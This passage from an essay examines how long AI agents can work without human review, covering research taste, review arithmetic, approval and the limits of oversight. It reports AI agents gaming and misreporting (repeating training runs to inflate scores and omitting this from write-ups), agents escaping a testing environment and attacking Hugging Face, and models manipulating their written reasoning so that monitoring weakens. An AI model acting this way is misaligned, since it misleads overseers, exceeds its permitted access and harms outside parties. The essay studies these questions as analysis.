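| 4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 9% |
| 40 | 15 | 37% |
| 160 | 121 | 75% |

As long as reviews are frequent, doubling the time between them roughly quadruples the hours wasted each time. But reviews cost something too. If one review costs as much as c hours of the agent's work, the cheapest interval between reviews is approximately

T = √(2c/λ)

With c at two hours, the agent in the table should get a review about every 13 hours. If it took wrong turns a quarter as often, it could run for 25 hours. To run ten times as long between reviews, it would have to take wrong turns a hundredth as often.

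The best interval between reviews also gets longer as agents get cheaper. If a review costs as much as eight hours of agent work instead of two, the interval doubles, even if the agent's judgement is no better. People may therefore leave agents alone for longer just because wasted agent time costs less. This reasoning fails when the agent is also using up scarce chips or a deadline is close.

### Tests of choosing questions and measures

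METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tests the first two decisions directly. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. Designing an evaluation means deciding which ability is worth measuring and what would count as having it. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

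The two verdicts can both be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR would pay to run. If so, the models improved a lot within a year but still produced nothing that METR wanted to use.

In another of METR's tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment or program can settle whether such an argument is good, so the rater has to judge how well the reasons support the conclusion. Researchers make a similar judgement when they read an ambiguous result. But people disagree about philosophical arguments too, so a model's score depends partly on whose ratings count as correct.

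METR (2026) also found poor judgement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which metrics of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

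METR had less evidence of its own on the next models. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests itself, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

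In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) described the model as a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries on Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text.

Some evidence suggests that models are better at having ideas than at judging them. A reference page titled *METR* describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, build and test the four insights. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging the quality of its ideas, tested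 its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

Anthropic reports a similar weakness in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams worked on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet like earlier models, Mythos 5.2 made "subtle yet pervasive" errors of judgement, such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was.

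In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and turned them into five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough, or nearly, for a workshop but not for the main part of a conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions. In trial runs, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people still had some influence on the direction.

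### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete projects. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access, but couldn't look up the findings because they weren't public. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

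The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions that closely matched the authors' own, so the choice of direction was not the main problem. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially. When they found no effect, they presented this as a substantive finding, although a test on a small dataset can easily miss a real effect.

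The agents also had plenty of warning. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing as before. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

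Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had six days for work that takes people months, so the test doesn't show that a person would have done better in the same time. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact scores, but they don't explain why the agents left time and money unused, or why AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, and nearly every failure recurred.

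Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar outcome on a larger benchmark of 25 machine-learning problems. Agents get 12 hours and access to powerful chips, and have to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

Agents also struggled when people had already chosen the question and the measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for post-training, the later stage of a model's training. The method had to score better than a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

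Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 said its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both agents had noted that the repeats would inflate their scores, so at least part of this was reward hacking rather than a misreading of the results.

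Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a partial version of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, even though the method was known to work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test made the opposite mistake and kept to weak approaches for too long. Training agents either to give up sooner or to persist longer would therefore fix one mistake and make the other worse.

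When to give up on an idea depends on how often good ideas fail at first. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and bad ideas give a negative result 95% of the time. If good ideas give a negative result only 10% of the time, one negative result lowers the chance that the idea is good to about 10%. But if good ideas give a negative result 60% of the time, because of programming errors or poorly chosen settings, the chance is still 39% after one negative result and 20% after three independent ones. Experienced researchers have a rough sense of these rates in their own field. An agent that misjudges them will drop good ideas or keep bad ones, even if it reads every result correctly.

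Poor taste explains at most part of the shortfall in Epoch's test. Fable 5 failed to match SDPO's score even when it had the text of the SDPO paper, so it also had trouble carrying out a good idea chosen by someone else.

### Why mathematics went differently

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem. The algorithm runs faster than was thought possible under a widely used hypothesis. The task was at least as hard as any in the tests above, and the agent worked out its own approach.

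Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, took more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because a person with excellent taste steered much of the work, the proof can't show whether Claude would have found the same route alone.

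A fixed, checkable goal explains part of the difference between these successes and the failed research projects:

| Work | Who chose the question | What counted as success | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT algorithm | earlier researchers | a valid proof | found |
| Riemann hypothesis | earlier researchers | a valid proof | proved |
| New training method | Epoch AI | a higher score in training runs | at best 15% of the human gain |
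| Two AI research papers | the original authors | evidence that would convince an expert | both rejected |
| New evaluations | the agent | usefulness to METR's staff | none useful |

Mathematicians already knew that the two mathematical problems were worth solving, so choosing them took no judgement. The measure of success was also settled. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

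But Epoch's agents also had a fixed goal and a numerical score, and they did badly. The quality of the check probably matters more than whether there is one. A training run can score well by luck, but rerunning a proof checker won't make a wrong proof pass. Checking a proof also needs no new training run, so an agent can make many more failed attempts. Epoch's agents had to test all their ideas within 3,000 hours of chip time.

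Mathematics still requires some judgement, because an agent looking for a proof has to choose which intermediate results to aim for and which approaches to abandon. The checker can only verify that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. The 3-SAT algorithm is therefore good evidence that a model can make these choices well within a problem, at least when it can recognise success with certainty.

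The contrast has two other possible explanations. The models that did the mathematics may have been better. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, while the 3-SAT model was an internal one from October. People also hear about the successful proofs but may not hear how many other problems the same models failed to solve. To help tell whether the contrast comes from these factors or from the quality of the check, a company could give the model that solved 3-SAT the kind of task set by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues.

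### Fast feedback and possible substitutes

Many researchers think agents are poor at judging what is worth doing because reinforcement learning depends on quick scores. A coding problem may take a minute to score, but a research direction may take a year to prove its worth. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a project failed because of a wrong direction or poor execution, so the model may learn the wrong lesson.

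The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, whose set-up had not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, but it had too little early data there to be sure. AI companies have also deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so the speed-up might come as much from their effort as from the fast feedback.

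On METR's evaluation-design task, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. This is evidence against the strongest version of the explanation, that models can improve only where a program scores them quickly. Either some judgement carries over from work that a program can check, or companies have found other ways to train it. People who expect judgement to improve quickly generally point to three such ways.

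#### Learning from people's preferences

Experts can pick the better proposal from each of many pairs of research proposals. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on that model's scores, which take seconds to produce. This avoids the delay, but experts' time is expensive, and 10,000 comparisons at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours.

The larger problem is that the agent learns which proposals experts like, and experts often misjudge which ideas will turn out to be important. An agent trained this way might write very persuasive proposals for unremarkable research. The second model would also need to be a good judge, and models still score philosophical arguments worse than people do. Another difficulty is that Kirgis and colleagues' agents already had critics that found many of the real faults, but the agents could not work out how to respond to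 them.

#### Learning to forecast results

An agent can also predict the result of an experiment before running it, and training can reward accurate predictions. Finished experiments could provide thousands of examples immediately, as long as the model hasn't already seen the results. This would directly train the model to judge whether an idea will work, a skill that Mythos Preview lacked.

Good forecasts also help an agent avoid pointless experiments. If an experiment has two possible outcomes and the agent is 99% sure of one, running it gives the agent only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Forecasting can show which results would be informative, but not which ones matter. The result of a coin toss, for example, is as uncertain as possible but not worth a week of investigation. Published experiments are also a biased set of examples, since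 researchers publish more successes than failures.

#### Trying many directions

Agents might not need good judgement if they can afford to try many ideas. Suppose one in four of an expert's ideas is good, but only one in 40 of an agent's. For a 90% chance of at least one good idea, the expert has to try eight and the agent 91. The agent is still cheaper if each of its attempts costs less than a twelfth as much as the expert's.

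Someone still has to recognise the good ideas among the 91. Suppose the experiments always detect a good idea but also give a positive result for 5% of bad ones. Then 87% of the expert's apparent successes are real, but only 34% of the agent's are, because the agent tests many more bad ideas for each good one. Retesting each apparent success with an independent experiment raises the agent's figure to 91%. Epoch's agents instead repeated their experiments to get a lucky score.

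When results can be checked perfectly, as in game decompilation, an agent with poor judgement about what to try only needs more attempts. This is why trying many directions works so well for proofs. In machine learning, both the extra attempts and the repeated runs need chips, which may already be scarce. Trying many directions also works only after someone has chosen a measure of success, so it can't replace judgement about what to measure.

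### Forecasts of automated researchers

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

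The best researchers are valuable largely because they choose good problems, so an AI that replaced them would need taste at least as good as theirs, or a way to do without it. The main evidence cited is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about two. This is relevant to how much work agents can do, but it is weak evidence about their taste, because a company could double its pace with agents that only carry out its researchers' ideas.

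The forecast therefore also assumes that taste improves along with models' other abilities, that enough cheap experiments can make up for weaker taste, or both. METR's ratings of evaluation design support the first assumption, since another year of similar progress could take models well above METR's bar. But one rough rating from each of two years is weak evidence of a trend, and the best human researchers may be far above that bar. Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Naam's objection to forecasts based on tidy benchmarks applies most strongly to taste, which those benchmarks hardly test.

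OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 requires less judgement than a fully autonomous researcher would, because the system it describes can work under human supervision and people could still make the most important choices. OpenAI calls its current agents, which carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, an "automated research intern". These agents need little judgement about what is worth doing, because people choose the question, and usually the measure, before the work starts. How much judgement the 2028 system will need depends on how much its supervisors leave to it.

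OpenAI could therefore meet its target while its best people still have better taste than any model. The AI Futures Project's forecast would then be wrong, unless cheap experiments had made up for the models' weaker taste.

New tests should soon give better evidence on which outcome is more likely. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on more papers, with models including Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its own tests. If the AI Futures Project is right, during 2027 agents in tests like these should begin to produce work that the original researchers would accept.

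## Who sets the goal and who checks the result

Suppose an agent had all the judgement that today's agents lack. It studies the online shop's falling sales and correctly concludes that the delivery charge is putting customers off. It still can't abolish the charge on its own, because the shop belongs to somebody else. The owner may already know that she loses orders because of the charge and keep it anyway, because delivering small orders for free would cost her more. She may be about to sell the business and want no changes until then. If the agent abolishes the charge and the shop runs out of money, she has to answer to the staff and the bank.

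An agent can be good at choosing what to do, a skill that includes research taste, without having the authority to choose it. Training can improve the skill, but the authority comes from the people the agent works for, whose aims can change and who answer for the outcome. They use that authority when they set the goal, approve a risky action, and accept the result. Each of these steps can limit how long an agent works alone.

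### Setting the goal

An agent's work is useful only while somebody still wants the result. If there is a 5% chance each week that a company changes its plans enough to alter a task, a one-week job will usually finish before that happens, but there is a 74% chance that the task will change during a 26-week job. Better judgement doesn't lower this risk, because the goal was right when the agent started. Somebody can send the agent the new plan without ending the run, but that still counts as an intervention.

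Turning a wish into a goal that an agent can pursue alone also takes work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, advises giving an agent a stopping condition that a program can measure, such as "load this page in under a second" rather than "improve the user experience." A person has to define the goal this way before a long run starts, and whatever they leave out will be missing for the whole run.

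Scientists already share some of this work with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when they were exploring broad directions, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. These were conversations with a chatbot, so scientists may divide the work differently with agents that run for days.

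### Approving risky actions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy included almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified the actions and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that had to ask before every irreversible action would stop once every 125 actions on average. If irreversible actions came up at random, it would get through 100 actions without stopping 45% of the time. An agent that stopped at 11 p.m. and got no answer until 9 a.m. would lose ten hours.

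How often an agent has to stop for approval depends on the job. An agent that fixes bugs in a copy of the code may never need approval, while one that answers customers' emails may need it constantly. The harness can avoid many of these stops by making actions reversible. For example, the agent can save its emails as drafts and keep working, and a person can approve the whole batch in the morning.

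People also get tired of approving things, which Osmani calls approval fatigue. Every request feels the same, whatever it would do. Somebody who has approved 200 harmless requests in a day may give the same two seconds to one that deletes customer records. Codex's Auto-review feature passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent, which shortens the wait but means that no person has looked at those actions.

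### The arithmetic of review

Let v be the hours a person needs to check what an agent produces in one hour. If the agent runs for T hours a day and people have H hours a day for checking, the queue of unchecked work grows each day by

v × T − H

hours, as long as this number is positive. Suppose an hour of the agent's work takes two hours to check. If the agent runs for eight hours a day and its reviewer has four hours, the queue grows by 12 hours a day. The agent could stop after two hours each day and the company would accept just as much work.

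| Time to check one agent-hour | Agent-hours covered by four hours of review | Queue after five 8-hour days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 2 | 60 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 | 20 hours |
| 30 minutes | 8 | none |
| 10 minutes | 24 | none |

A faster agent makes the problem worse because it produces more work to check each hour. When the queue is long, the agent also builds on its mistakes for longer before anybody finds them.

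Checking also limits how much a person can gain from delegating. If checking a piece of work takes a quarter as long as doing it by hand, someone who checks everything can get at most four times as much done, however fast the agent is. If she sends back half of everything she checks, including redone work, the limit falls to two times.

In October, agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. A researcher who spent all day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Much of it probably needs no checking, because agents make failed attempts and intermediate files that nobody uses, but researchers can't be reading everything their agents do.

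In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy where the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. The capacity to verify then limits growth. They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

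*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and its partners, offers some support. The more than 600 scientists surveyed reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. These are the scientists' own impressions, and the backlog may reflect a shortage of laboratory time more than a shortage of reviewers.

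### What sampling and automatic checks miss

A reviewer can check a random sample instead of everything. Checking one piece in ten cuts two hours of review to 12 minutes, so four hours of review covers 20 hours of agent work. Sampling is good at detecting common faults. If 20 pieces are faulty and each has a 10% chance of being in the sample, the reviewer will see at least one of them 88% of the time. If only one piece is faulty, the reviewer will miss it 90% of the time, even if the fault is a serious one, such as exposing every customer's address.

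Sampling also works better for many small jobs than for one long job. A reviewer who reads ten of 100 separate bug fixes learns something about the other 90. But in a program with 100 connected parts, a fault in one part that nobody read can break the whole program.

Automatic checks reduce the time a person needs to review each piece of work. If they cover four fifths of what a reviewer would otherwise examine, a two-hour review takes 24 minutes. But they only catch problems that somebody thought to test for, and agents can pass them with work that is wrong or forbidden.

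One recent project replaced much of the human review with a second model. *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) describes a report on six American programmes that subsidise broadband. Wallsten, an economist, chose the questions, research designs and comparison groups. Claude, running as an agent, assembled the data, wrote the code and estimated the results. Wallsten reviewed the results and design choices at each step but read only some of the code. OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to re-estimate the results, and 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables matched. The other two were rounding errors. The project took about two weeks, and Wallsten thinks it would once have taken him a year with a research assistant.

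The match is strong evidence that Claude's statistical code did what Wallsten intended. It is weaker evidence that the data were correct, because Codex started from the data Claude had assembled, although it also checked substantial parts of how Claude had built them. It is no evidence that the comparison groups were fair, because unfair groups would have produced the same wrong answer in both programs. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because different models may have the same blind spots.

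### How people supervise agents now

In Anthropic's study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew quickly. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

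The reasons for stopping show how much depended on the user's authority:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
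| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of the agent's stops were to offer a choice or clarify a request, and almost a quarter were to get access or approval. A more skilled agent could make some of the choices itself, but it would still need someone to give it a password. People rarely interrupted to change the requirements, as you might expect when most stretches of work last less than a minute. They would have far more time to change their minds during a month-long run.

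People supervised complex work less closely than simple work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the actions by customers' agents had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who approve fewer actions in advance. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

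Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code, which covers about 235,000 people up to April 2026, found that average use was 20 hours a week, so directing an agent is a large part of the job for many users. The scientists in Liao and colleagues' study also stayed involved, asking for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

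Some developers accept work with very little outside review. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, on GitHub. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from developers who used Claude Code, the developers merged (accepted) 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. In every period Hua studied, the median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. The developers may have read the code carefully before proposing it, and many were working on their own projects, where there may have been no one else to ask.

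Hua's main result suggests that people's pace may limit how much agents get done. In June 2026, an American export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. More than 90% were merged anyway, so the share had little room to rise. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched to the newer model did not clearly merge more pull requests per week. Perhaps they could think of and start only a limited number of jobs. They may also have used the better models for larger changes, which a count of pull requests wouldn't show.

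METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, found a much larger difference between models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

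This design avoids some problems METR had before. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their earlier comparison of work with and without AI had become unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the time spent on a task was hard to measure when somebody ran several agents at once. In the pilot, everybody had an AI, and METR counted only the hours when the person was active.

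The pilot therefore measures how much more work people can supervise in an hour with a better model. If the factor of 1.8 held more widely, they could supervise nearly twice as much. But the pilot was a small test of one task, and METR had chosen the goal and the measure of success. Participants didn't have to decide whether the script was worth speeding up or take responsibility for the result.

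OpenAI says its people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These decisions limit runs differently from the review queue, because people may stop agents that are still making progress.

### Why operators limit runs on purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a group of them had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. The agents could have kept running, but OpenAI no longer trusted them to run in that environment.

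Dishonesty is another reason to keep runs short. An agent that hides a failure or inflates a score, as agents did in Epoch AI's research test, leaves its operator with a misleading record. Many developers check for misconduct by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Kahn, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this "is progressively diminishing". Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they sometimes complete complicated tasks without any. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, operators may shorten runs or restrict what agents can reach, even as the agents become more capable.

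Even a very reliable agent can have good reason to stop and ask a person before an irreversible action. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $5 million. The average loss is $500, while two minutes of a person's time at $120 an hour costs $4. Asking first is worthwhile, provided the person has a fair chance of spotting the problem. It usually isn't worthwhile if somebody could undo the mistake in a minute.

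Legal liability adds to the cost of mistakes. A customer who loses money because of an agent will seek compensation from the company that ran it, since the agent has no money and can't be sued. The company will want to know who approved the action and what the agent was allowed to do. Catalini and colleagues expect businesses to start insuring agents' work. Insurance would let a company accept more risk, but insurers would probably set their own limits.

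Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from looser rules, but approval fatigue is a good reason to take the argument seriously. Work outside software is a harder problem, because code can be tested before anybody uses it, while checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

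### Whether people will keep setting the goals

Some people think humans will always have to set the goals, because better judgement would not make an agent's choice of goals legitimate. If a town council is choosing between a new road and a new bus line, for example, an agent might predict better than the councillors which one residents will prefer in ten years. But residents can vote the councillors out, while the agent is accountable to nobody. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI systems that build better AI systems, saying that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

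The need for legitimacy explains why somebody has to set the goal, but not how often they have to set it. Voters choose a council every few years, and owners can leave a business to its managers for just as long. An agent could in principle run for a year on one legitimate instruction, provided people could see what it was doing and stop it.

Others therefore expect human input to shrink to rare, high-level instructions as trust grows. Osmani describes a manager agent that starts work when something triggers it, delegates to other agents, checks their output, and returns only with the decisions a person must make. He says people with such a set-up may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents. The habits of experienced Claude Code users only partly support the prediction, since these users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often.

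Trust also takes a long record to justify. If an agent completes n similar jobs without a serious failure, its operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean jobs show only that the rate is probably below 10%, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. A company could collect a record of 3,000 ten-minute jobs in weeks. If the jobs took a month each, 100 agents would need two and a half years, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then. People will therefore probably stop checking short, frequent jobs long before they stop checking long ones.

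Catalini and colleagues raise a problem for both positions. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it as juniors, and agents are taking over those parts. In time, fewer people may be able to tell whether an agent's work is good. A person might still set the goal and approve the result, but the approval would be little evidence of the work's quality. Catalini and colleagues suggest that practice on simulated tasks could replace some of the lost experience.
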